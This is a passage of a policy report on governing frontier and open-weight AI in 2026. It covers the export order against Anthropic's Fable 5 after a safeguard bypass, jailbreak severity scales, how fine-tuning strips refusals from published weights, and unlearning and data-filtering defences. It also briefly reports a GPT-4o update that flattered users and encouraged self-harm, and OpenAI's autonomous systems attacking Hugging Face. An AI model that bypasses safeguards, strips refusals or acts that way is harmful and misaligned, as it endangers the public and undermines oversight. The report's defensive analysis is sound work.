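In a fuller draft, Anthropic adds the scores to give a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the result if it seems too low for the danger, but they may not lower it. A bypass that scores zero for capability gain gets level 0 whatever its other scores. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon finding would be level 0. Officials could have disputed that, but they would then have been arguing about whether other models could do the same things, which testers can check.

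Capability gain depends on the date of the assessment. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that led a model to discover the flaw then would have rated as severe, but the same bypass would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. So whenever a strong open-weight model comes out, some bypasses of closed models become less serious on this scale, even though the closed models haven't changed. This is a sensible way to measure marginal risk, because blocking one source of information does little when there are ten others. But a low rating can also mean that a dangerous ability has become common. Testers also have to keep measuring other models to keep the ratings accurate.

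On the day of the partial exemption, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a different scale in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). It also considers breadth, danger and how many people could obtain the technique. Its remaining criterion is whether a bypass works only for a single question or also for long tasks that a model carries out by itself. The larger difference is that CNAS wants the Commerce Department's AI testing centre and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported bypass, try it on other companies' models and judge its severity, so that developers don't grade their own failures. The two agencies would need enough staff to do this in days.

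### What control over the model was worth

The government stopped Fable 5 quickly despite slow lawmaking. The letter arrived three days after the release, and customers lost access that evening. But because the law was old, Commerce had to use regulations designed for things that cross borders. Congress had not decided whether those regulations should also apply to a service that people use from abroad.

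Lutnick named two products, so the order didn't need a definition of a frontier model either. That avoids the trouble with compute thresholds, but other developers can't tell whether their next model will be treated the same way. The House members asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether the department had tested them all against the same standard.

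Officials learned of the bypass from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. If the model had been used only internally, they might have depended on Anthropic to tell them. Officials still needed a way to judge the warning. Anthropic says it spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government, Amazon and others, so much of the assessment took place after the shutdown. A standing process of the kind CNAS recommends might have produced an answer within a few days, or at least shown officials how uncertain they should be.

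Kimi K2.7 remained available throughout. If it could do everything in the Amazon report, withdrawing Fable 5 took very little away from attackers, while defenders lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks. The order would have been much more useful if the bypass had unlocked Mythos's distinctive ability to combine several vulnerabilities into a working attack by itself. In *Anthropic’s Fable model is back*, Kahn (2026) saw no sign in early July that an open-weight model could do that, but expected one to manage it within months. Until then, a government that can shut off the closed model can keep that ability away from most attackers.

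The remedy was also badly matched to the danger. Export law distinguishes people by nationality, but the problem was a type of request, which an American criminal could make as easily as a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, it could have complied with the order and left the bypass open to every US citizen. Anthropic eventually fixed the problem with an improved classifier, a small AI system that screens requests and blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Blocked Fable 5 requests go to an older model. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than before, but everyone can still use the model for other requests. CNAS lists several responses short of a shutdown, from repairing the specific fault to restricting access to people who have verified their identity. A short suspension might still have been reasonable while Anthropic trained the classifier,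 if officials had good evidence that the bypass was as bad as they believed.

### Criticism and defence of the order

Administration officials say Anthropic brought the order on itself. They had told the company that this release would be the first test of the voluntary arrangements in an executive order of June 2, and they thought it dismissed their concerns. Sacks said export controls were a reluctant last resort against a company that put its product ahead of safety. It helps their case that the warning came from Amazon, which had invested in Anthropic and had little reason to exaggerate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that month that the government should be able to block dangerous models. But he wanted such decisions to depend on outside assessment, with protection against political favouritism, and the company had neither before the shutdown.

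Some critics suspected that the government had singled Anthropic out. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company earlier in the year after it refused to allow the use of its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order. This evidence of a political motive is circumstantial, and Anthropic was not the only company under pressure. Later in June, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, though at the government's request rather than under an order.

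Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the American approach volatile and ad hoc. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days. Chatham House also objects that restricting models around the time of release does not slow the development of more capable ones. That is true, but officials were trying to prevent the misuse of a particular product, and the order should be judged on that. The harm to allies is a stronger objection, since their cyber defenders lost a tool for finding flaws before attackers find them.

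The terms that ended the order left most of this unresolved. Lutnick's letter of June 30 recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by two of Legion's lawyers, notes that the letter contains no criteria for reimposing it and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Anthropic wants Congress to write rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. Rozenshtein thinks Congress will have to act if the government intends to switch frontier models on and off.

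Kahn reports that after the order, many more American companies began talking about open-weight models as a fallback, and European companies were especially worried about relying on American AI. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, predicts that such restrictions will push other countries in the same direction. If many customers switched, probably to Chinese models, the order could weaken American control over how people use advanced AI. But Kahn describes companies discussing a switch, and few may have made one.

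## What publishing the weights makes irreversible

If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on June 9, it could have deleted them from its site three days later, but every saved copy would have kept working. The improved classifier Anthropic later added against the bypass would not have protected those copies either.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) lists 16 unsolved problems in making published models safer, from choosing the training data to tracing copies. Much of the difficulty arises because most safeguards on a hosted model are separate from its weights.

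### Which safeguards survive

| Safeguard | On a hosted model | On a downloaded copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring | The developer records requests and looks for misuse | Requests never reach the developer |
| Classifiers | Separate programs block dangerous requests and answers | The user can leave them out |
| Bans | The developer closes the accounts of people who break its rules | The user needs no account |
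| Patches | The developer corrects the model for all customers at once | The old version remains until its user chooses to replace it |
| Withdrawal | The developer switches the model off | Websites can delete the file, but saved copies still work |
| Trained refusals | The model declines some requests | The refusals come with the weights, but users can remove them |
| Missing knowledge | The model never learned some dangerous material | The gap remains until someone fills it |

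A company that runs the published model for others can restore some of these safeguards. For example, a cloud provider that rents out access to GLM-5.2 can screen requests just as Anthropic does. Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that checks text and images against rules written in plain language, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Such tools help honest businesses avoid accidents, but someone planning an attack can run the model without them.

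In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading over 3 million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues.

The only safeguards that remain in a model once its weights are published are trained refusals and gaps in its knowledge, and refusals are fragile. People have published thousands of text models fine-tuned to disable safeguards, and modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Users can also weaken refusals by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning fine-tuning damaged a model's safety training and standard tests often missed the change.

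Losing safeguards matters more for larger models, because they have more dangerous capabilities for refusals to block. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues compared models with and without their safeguards on biological, chemical and hacking tasks in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*. The difference in dangerous capability grew with model size across two families of models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights.

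### What testers found in current models

Testers often don't need to remove any safeguards. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published hacking tests of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Its report, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, describes its tests of recent open-weight models as "largely unimpeded by safeguards". DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but the testers still completed the evaluation.

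SaferAI, a nonprofit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it, according to The Next Web.

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports more mixed results. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of 10 longer tasks in which it had to build a working exploit from a known flaw. The longer tasks did not state a criminal purpose, which probably explains the difference and may explain SaferAI's result too. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models CAISI tested, although CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

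CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai may use on its hosted service. CAISI tested the American models' safeguards as customers encounter them, with classifiers switched on. The comparison is fair as a measure of what a stranger can obtain, but not of how well the companies trained their models to refuse. CAISI calls its results a lower bound on misuse because it left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place.

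Closed models also vary widely in how well their safeguards work. FAR.AI, a safety research group, tested four of them for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. Regulators therefore can't assume that every closed model is well guarded, but the developers of Grok and Gemini could still fix their models' safeguards for all users.

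### What the same weights can do later

A developer decides to publish a model's weights based on what it knows at the time. The published weights don't change, but people can later make the model more capable by fine-tuning it on new material, connecting it to better tools or letting it reason for longer before it answers. Casper and colleagues call this unused potential a "capability overhang" and say that nobody understands it well for open-weight models.

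One of AISI's tests shows how this could happen. A model has to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI counts how many steps each model completes as it uses more tokens, up to 100 million. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11, but using more tokens did not get it much further. AISI could not tell whether it lacked hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan. If planning was the obstacle, better software for managing the task might get the same weights past step 11.

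Cost can change too. A full run of that test cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. When computing gets cheaper, an attacker can afford more attempts with the same model.

Developers can try to anticipate some of this. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it to perform malicious tasks and measured how dangerous it became. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. Even a careful test covers only the techniques that exist at the time. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Z.ai announced a two-week delay in publishing GLM-5.3's weights because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai used the time to test and strengthen its safeguards. Two weeks is long enough to find an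 obvious fault, but too short to learn what thousands of users will do with the weights over the next year.

The danger from a published model can also fall, as companies fix the software flaws it can find and stronger models make it less useful to an attacker. Unlike the developer of a closed model, its developer can't respond when the danger rises or falls, and has to rely on defences improving faster than the model's uses.

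### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

Since users can remove refusals, researchers have tried to build models that lack the dangerous knowledge. They measure success by how much further training it takes for the knowledge to appear. Each training step adjusts the weights slightly after the model processes a small batch of text.

The older approach starts with a finished model and tries to make it forget. "Circuit breaking", for example, trains a model so that its internal activity becomes scrambled when a forbidden subject comes up. Another method, TAR, simulates fine-tuning attacks during training so that the model learns to resist them. Developers often report that their defences withstand thousands of steps of hostile training. According to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers attack these defences, the best hold for only several hundred steps and many fail within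 dozens. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also concludes that current methods of making models forget fail after a few steps. The sturdier defences also tend to damage the model's fluency and general knowledge.

Filtering the training data has lasted much longer. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, removing text related to biological threats before training. Their filter has two stages:

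1. A program searches each document for terms from a list of specialised vocabulary. About 91.6% of the documents in the main training data contain fewer than two of these terms, and the program keeps them without further checks.
2. A small language model, trained on examples that experts had labelled, reads the remaining documents and removes those it judges too close to the forbidden subject.

The filtering used less than 1% of the computing that training did. The researchers also tried a stricter version that skipped the second stage and discarded every document the first stage flagged, about one in twelve. They tested the models on questions about harmless biology closely related to dangerous work. When the models had to complete an answer without seeing a list of options, those trained on filtered data did no better than chance. Their scores in other subjects did not fall.

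The researchers then trained the filtered models on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, over 10,000 steps. The models still resisted substantially, more than ten times as much as the older defences. But the attack used only about 1/1,800 as much text as the models' original training, which used 550 billion tokens. Casper and colleagues warn that thousands of training steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Suitable text may be harder to get than computing power, but they consider it unclear how much this would hinder an attacker.

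Filtering also fails if a user or search tool supplies the missing information, because the filtered models could still use a relevant passage in their prompt. Circuit breaking helped against this, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining it with filtering, but no combination they tested withstood further training and supplied text together. A model that has to look up the information may still be less useful than one trained on it, since human experts search better than novices, but nobody seems to have tested this in large models.

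Filtering training data works best when it removes a whole scientific field, and less well on narrow topics or general tendencies such as rudeness. One attempt to filter gpt-oss's data had little effect. Hacking knowledge may be especially hard to filter out, because defending a network requires much of the same knowledge as attacking one.

### Modules that a developer can delete

Filtering, which Anthropic calls "a blunt instrument", produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. A developer that wants to offer advanced virology to a vetted laboratory and withhold it from everyone else has to train two models. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic and the software company AE Studio published a way to get both from a single training run. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) calls the method GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules.

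GRAM adds a small block of extra weights, called a module, to each layer of the model for every sensitive subject, such as virology. Training on general text adjusts the ordinary weights. Training on virology text always adjusts the virology module but adjusts the ordinary weights only some of the time. Most of what the model learns about virology therefore ends up in the module, which the developer can later delete. For an open-weight release, the developer would do this before publishing the weights.

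The researchers trained a model with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module reduced the model's performance on that subject nearly as much as never training on it. With filtering, they would have needed five training runs to produce the five versions they compared.

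GRAM did better than filtering when half of the training data had no subject labels, and much real data lacks such labels. On the subjects they were supposed to lack, filtered models did as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through training, while GRAM did only as well as one 60% of the way through. Once labelled virology text has made the virology module specialise, what the model learns from unlabelled virology text seems to collect there too.

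The tests of resistance were much milder than those in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues tried to restore each deleted subject with about half a million tokens of further training, 1/600 as many as that paper used. They say this represents a limited adversary, and they expect one with more data or computing power to recover part of the ability. Their largest model had 5 billion weights, about 1/80 as many as Llama 3.1 405B. They also don't know how GRAM interacts with the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

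Deletion removed relatively more as the models grew, but the larger models were still better at the deleted subjects than the smaller ones, which matters more to someone worried about weapons. Roland and colleagues describe the work as preliminary, and Anthropic has not used it in the models it sells. So filtering has the best record of resistance so far, while GRAM would be cheaper for a developer that wants several versions. Neither has been shown to make a published frontier model safe.

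### Marginal risk

Much of the dispute about releasing weights is over what to compare a model with. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools make possible. If a search engine and three other models give the same dangerous answer, releasing a fourth model adds little risk. OpenAI used this reasoning when it released gpt-oss, which it had concluded was no more dangerous than models already available.

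This is a sensible way to judge a single release, but Transformer points out that the baseline changes with each release. Suppose each new open-weight model makes an attack 5% easier than the last. No developer would withhold a model over 5%, yet after 15 releases the attack would be about twice as easy. A regulator could catch this by also comparing each model with what was available on a fixed date, such as the start of the previous year.

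The comparison also has to account for what help people can get from a model. Claude Opus 4.7 may be as capable of helping with hacking as GLM-5.2, but a criminal gains nothing from that if it refuses his requests. Publishing the weights of an equally capable model could therefore add considerable risk, even though a closed model already has the same abilities. The added risk is smaller if criminals can easily bypass a closed model's safeguards, as they could with Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in July 2026.

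AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (August 2025) puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. It found little evidence that open models were materially increasing catastrophic risk, partly because the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. The principle that restrictions need evidence still stands, but that assessment is out of date because it predates the large jump in hacking ability that AISI measured in closed models in April 2026.

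### The case for openness

People who defend open weights make several separate arguments, and not all of them depend on publishing the most capable models.

Safety researchers often need the weights themselves to examine a model's internal workings, repeat each other's experiments and test defences. AISI has a team that depends on this access, and DeepSeek's release of R1 let outsiders study a model close to the frontier. Developers could give selected researchers similar access to closed models, but then the developers would decide who gets it. The research mostly benefits later models, because a developer who learns of a fault in a published model can repair the next version but not the copies already in use.

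Open weights also increase competition. Businesses can adapt a model to their own work without paying to train one, and by August 2025 developers had shared over 160,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Llama. AISI's figures suggest that open models can also be cheaper to run. Research on the wider economic effects of open-weight models is scarce, so Özcan and colleagues infer the benefits from studies of open science and open-source software. Competition among frontier models may still be limited, because few companies can afford to train them and give them away.

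A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers does not have to send patient records to the developer. With a closed model, it has to rely on the developer's promise about how it handles the data, which AI Frontiers calls a "parchment guarantee". But the developer cannot see any requests to a model running on someone else's computers, so the arrangement that protects the hospital's data also prevents the developer from monitoring criminals.

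Companies that build on an open-weight model are also independent of its supplier, because nobody can withdraw the weights and a downloaded copy would keep working. The developer of a closed model may change it, raise the price or stop offering it, and a government order can cut off access too, as one did with Fable 5.

These benefits can be real even if publication is irreversible. Anthropic's Amodei accepts that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control, and he calls models without dangerous capabilities a public good. The dispute is therefore mainly about the few models that might be dangerous. For those, Rinehart's argument for waiting to regulate also applies to publication. A developer that waits three months loses three months of benefits but can still publish, while one that publishes too early cannot undo it. Waiting achieves much less if a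 competitor is about to publish an equally capable model.

### Whether openness favours defenders

Microsoft and other technology companies argued in a July 2026 open letter that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that open models let many teams find and repair vulnerabilities. Hugging Face provides a good example, having used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked it. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more.

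Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks the benefit of open models to defenders is overstated, because attackers adapt faster. He told TechCrunch that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot. After a flaw is found, someone has to write a fix, and every organisation that uses the software has to install it. A large software company with its own security team may gain more from an open model than its attackers do, while a small hospital running old software may end up worse off.

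Developers also disagree about how dangerous current open models are. After Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the frontier would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites a joint American and British test in July of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. Kimi K3 did not make the target run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, in any of the 41 tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in 20 tasks on average. This is good evidence that Kimi K3 was well behind, but we can infer little from it about GLM-5.3, a later model whose developer thought its abilities justified a delay.

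Open models trail closed ones on hacking, so defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before an open model of similar ability appears. How long they have is an empirical question. If they use the time well, publishing the weights later might favour defenders, even if publishing them immediately would have favoured attackers.

The case for openness is weaker in biology. Anthropic argues that a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defending a population would take years even in the best case. It cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for developing and distributing Covid-19 vaccines, as an example of how long this takes. Vaccines take much longer to deploy than software updates, and giving everyone a better model does little to speed up factories and clinical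 trials.

AI Frontiers replies that the model is only one of several places to stop an attack. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA can refuse suspicious orders, whether or not the customer used AI. Better screening is worth having in any case, but it can make up for a dangerous model's missing safeguards only if it is in place before the model is released. Amodei presents the imbalance in biology as a worry to test rather than an established fact. The technical remedies suit biology better than hacking, because a developer can leave out much of virology without making a model worse at ordinary work.

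### Stolen weights

A closed model can lose the same safeguards if someone steals its weights. The thief can run the model without monitoring or classifiers, and the developer cannot recall the copy. The July letter is right that keeping a model closed does not rule this out.

Theft of the weights is worse than publication in some respects. A developer that plans to publish can filter the training data, test what fine-tuning might unlock and warn defenders. A thief may take an internal version that nobody prepared for release, perhaps one that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. The developer may also not notice the theft, and then potential victims get no warning. Researchers and small businesses don't get a copy, so theft brings none of the benefits of openness.

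On the other hand, a stolen model may stay with very few people. An intelligence agency that stole one would have good reason to keep it secret, and any thief would need expensive chips to run it at scale. But a criminal group might sell the model or post it online, and it would then be much like any other open-weight model.

The technical remedies protect against theft to different degrees. A model trained on filtered data still lacks the knowledge that was filtered out after someone steals it. A developer that uses GRAM keeps the sensitive modules for its trusted customers, so a thief who copied the complete model would get those too. A developer could also publish most of a model and keep a few layers on a secure server, but Casper and colleagues report that in studies of small models, attackers could easily reconstruct the small withheld parts. Nobody knows how well withholding layers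 would work on a large model.

A rule that applies only when a developer releases a model does not prevent theft, because a thief can bypass the approval process. Security requirements would have to apply as soon as a developer has a model that would be dangerous if stolen, even if the developer never intends to sell or publish it.

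## Whom the law can reach once weights are public

Governments can give orders to the people and companies that handle a model, even though no order can disable the copies already saved. The Beijing company Moonshot AI announced the open-weight model Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and published it on July 27. Suppose an anonymous user fine-tunes it to remove its refusals and uploads the result. An American cloud company then rents out access to the altered model, an American insurer uses that service to assess claims, and a criminal group runs a private copy on its own chips.

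| Link in the chain | Who can command it | Main legal tools | What a command achieves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publisher (Moonshot) | China; other governments only through its foreign business | Chinese export controls, US sanctions, EU AI Act | May stop the next release, but not recall this one |
| Anonymous modifier | Nobody, until someone identifies them | Criminal law, if they broke it | Punishment after the fact |
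| Host (the cloud company) | The US government | Sanctions, or a ban on hosting | Cuts off customers who can't run the model themselves |
| Business user (the insurer) | Its ordinary regulators and its customers | Insurance, discrimination and privacy law; purchasing rules | Changes how the business uses the model |
| Private user (the criminal group) | Police, once they have a suspect | Criminal law | Little, before a crime |

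### From the publisher to the private copy

China has more power over the publisher, Moonshot, than any other government does. Beijing is reportedly considering export controls on the weights of its laboratories' most advanced models (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). Such a rule could stop a release before it happens, which no foreign government can do directly. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, doubts that Chinese officials will long tolerate the release of powerful models whose safeguards anyone can remove. Other governments can threaten only Moonshot's business abroad. Moonshot has something to lose there, because its revenue from paid access has reportedly tripled since it released K3.

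The person who modifies a model is hard to find and may have broken no law. Removing a model's refusals is not in itself a crime in most countries, and it takes far less computing than the EU's usual test requires for someone to count as the provider of a new model. Police can ask the site that received the upload for an email or internet address, but a careful user will have hidden both. Deleting the altered file probably achieves more than pursuing the person who made it, at least until someone uploads it again.

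A company that hosts a model is much easier to regulate because it has offices, a bank account and customer records, and can screen requests. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls on AI, argues that companies providing access to models are often best placed to deal with misuse. But many companies host published models, from Amazon and Microsoft to specialists such as Together AI and Fireworks. Any company with enough servers can do so, and an order to American hosts does not bind one in Singapore.

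Moonshot also has some power over hosts. Sharma reports that K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with the company. If the US Treasury forbade Americans to deal with Moonshot, large American hosts could no longer sign or pay for that agreement, even if no law banned hosting the model.

The insurer answers to its usual regulator whichever model it uses, and that regulator can order it to stop using the altered model or to check the results. This works well for harm to the insurer's customers but does nothing about what other people do with the same weights.

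Private copies are the hardest for the law to reach, but the hardware that large models require makes some of their users reachable. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At half a byte each, they fill 1.4 terabytes, which requires 18 Nvidia H100 chips. At $25,000 each, those chips cost about $450,000. Most people who want their own copy will therefore rent the chips, and a government can reach the company that rents them out. That company knows who pays, though usually not which model the customer runs. People can run smaller models without renting chips, and the criminal group in this example owns its chips.

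A legislature could make it a crime to possess a model. Britain proposed this in 2025 for AI models optimised to generate child sexual abuse material. Such an offence helps police once they have seized a suspect's computer, but doesn't help them identify suspects. Banning possession of K3 would also be much harder to justify, since most people who have a copy use it for ordinary work.

### The European exemption for open-source models

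The EU's AI Act exempts developers from some duties if they publish their models under a free and open-source licence. The licence must let anyone use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The exemption does not apply if the model poses systemic risk.

| Duty of the developer | Closed model | Open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
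| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | No | No | Yes |

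The exemption makes sense for most published models. Anyone can inspect the weights, so a company that builds on them depends less on the developer's documentation. The two remaining duties concern the training data, which nobody can learn from the weights.

A published model can fall outside the exemption because of its licence. The European Commission's guidelines exclude licences that forbid commercial use, restrict companies above a certain number of users, or require a separate commercial licence for particular uses. K3's clause on large hosts probably disqualifies the model. Developers also lose the exemption if they make money from the model itself, for instance by requiring customers to buy support.

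K3 probably counts as a systemic-risk model in any case, since three independent rankings placed it first, second and third respectively in July. Moonshot would then have to appoint a European representative, test the model and reduce its risks. The Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But Moonshot could withdraw K3 only by removing the file from its own pages and asking other sites to do the same. It would also learn of serious incidents only if someone reported them to it.

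Under the code of practice that accompanies the Act, companies that sign have to protect a model's weights only until they publish or delete them. They don't have to protect the weights if the model is less capable than one that anybody can already download. So Moonshot's release may lower the security required for other companies' closed models.

A separate exemption covers finished AI applications released under a free and open-source licence. Most of the Act does not apply to them unless they do something it prohibits, serve a high-risk purpose or are covered by the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI. A European insurer that used K3 to price life insurance would therefore still have to follow the high-risk rules, once they apply, even though the model was free.

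### Why export law leaves published weights alone

American export controls generally don't apply to published information. The regulations treat technology or software as published once the public can get it, for example from an open website, and share it without restriction. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes how much AI development this leaves outside these controls. There are good reasons for the exemption. Licensing an item is pointless if a foreign army can download it anyway, and requiring a license to publish raises free-speech problems.

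When the Biden administration first tried to control weights, it kept the exemption and left open-weight models out completely. Its January 2025 rule would have required a licence to export a closed model's weights if the developer had used more than 10^26 operations to train it, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Nobody could have exported them to China or Russia. In most of the world, only companies from the closest US allies could have stored them, in data centres that met strict security standards, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

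The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight ones, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Restricting a model makes little sense when anyone can download a better one. But the exemption meant that a strong open-weight release from China could end American controls on an American company's weights, although those weights were no less dangerous than before. A developer could also publish a model's weights for everyone without a licence, even if it needed one to send them to a single company in Brazil. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025.

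The US government could narrow the exemption for published information, as it did in 2020. Under a rule from that year, the Commerce Department keeps control over certain computer files that a 3D printer can turn directly into a gun, even after someone posts them online. A similar exception for dangerous weights would bind American developers and websites but would have much less effect on a laboratory that publishes from Beijing.

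In September 2026 Khawam argued that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. K3's path from developer to user suggests two. Before publication, one company has the weights and can wait for permission to release them. After publication, people who want to run a very large model still need to buy or rent chips. Export licensing can do little about the downloads in between, because users don't ask anyone for approval.

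Licensing downloads would require users to request access. Just Security objects that developers would have to check who their users are, which would destroy the main benefit of open access, and that export controls do little about domestic misuse. This objection is strong against a rule for all open models, but weaker if a government restricts only the few that testers have found dangerous, since those might otherwise not be released at all.

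### Proposals to ban Chinese models

In August 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios suggested that the administration opposed export controls on open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). By July 2026, Kratsios was accusing Moonshot of large-scale distillation from American models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible. The table lists the main measures that officials and legislators have adopted or considered.

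| Measure | Whom it would bind | Status in mid-October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removal of DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems within 30 days | The Defense Department | Law since December 2025 |
| Adding Moonshot to the Entity List | Companies that supply Moonshot | Not done |
| Executive order on liability for hosting Chinese models | American hosts | Reportedly considered in the summer |
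| China FIREWALL Act | Federal agencies and companies that sell them software | Introduced on October 1 |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | The Defense Department and its suppliers | Proposed |

Putting a company on the Entity List would affect American users less than people in the debate suggest. A listing requires a licence to export American goods and technology to the company, but doesn't forbid anyone to use the company's products. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, in January 2025, and American companies, including Hugging Face, have continued to use its models.

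A ban on using or hosting Chinese models would be stricter, and its supporters are right that the government could enforce much of it. Large companies have auditors, lawyers and employees who may report violations, and few would risk prosecution to save money on software. Congress used this method in 2024, when it made it illegal for app stores and hosting companies to carry TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld that statute in January 2025. An executive order would be more vulnerable in court. In 2020 courts blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok because the emergency powers he relied on do not let a president regulate the import of information. Sharma thinks a true ban on downloads may not be lawful, and points out that every restriction Congress has enacted so far on Chinese models works through the government's own purchasing.

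Purchasing rules can still affect private companies. The China FIREWALL Act would cover software built on a Chinese model, so an American company couldn't sell a federal agency a product that used Qwen (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*). In July, Senator Tom Cotton asked for wider limits on what contractors may use (Prokerala, *US senator warns against Chinese AI models*). Companies with both government and private customers might drop Chinese models altogether rather than maintain two versions of a product.

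Any of these rules needs a definition of a Chinese model. A commentary from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, raises the cases of a Chinese model that an American startup has improved and a derivative hosted in Europe. The Senate's defence bill would cover models "substantially derived" from restricted ones, whether by fine-tuning, merging, distillation or compression, so renaming a model wouldn't evade the rule. But a company that trains its own model partly on text generated by Qwen may not know whether its model is covered, and an inspector couldn't easily tell from the weights. Southeast Asian developers have deliberately built their main regional models on a mixture of American and Chinese ones.

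Opponents also say that a ban would not stop the most worrying users, such as a criminal group with its own chips, but would take a tool away from law-abiding companies. Hugging Face, for example, had to submit real attack commands to a model to analyse the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's models, and the closed models it tried refused to process them. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware instead and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. Under a ban on corporate use, an American company in the same position would have had to find another open-weight model or do the work by hand. An exception for security research would cover that case, and the China FIREWALL Act contains one for government agencies.

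The cost to ordinary businesses could be larger. An Atlantic Council commentary cites a survey by the startup investor Y Combinator in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products. The commentary's author is a partner in a venture capital firm that invests in AI. The survey covered open-weight models from every country, so we can't infer from it how many founders a ban on Chinese models would hurt. American alternatives are also appearing. The startup Reflection AI released a model with 501 billion weights in October.

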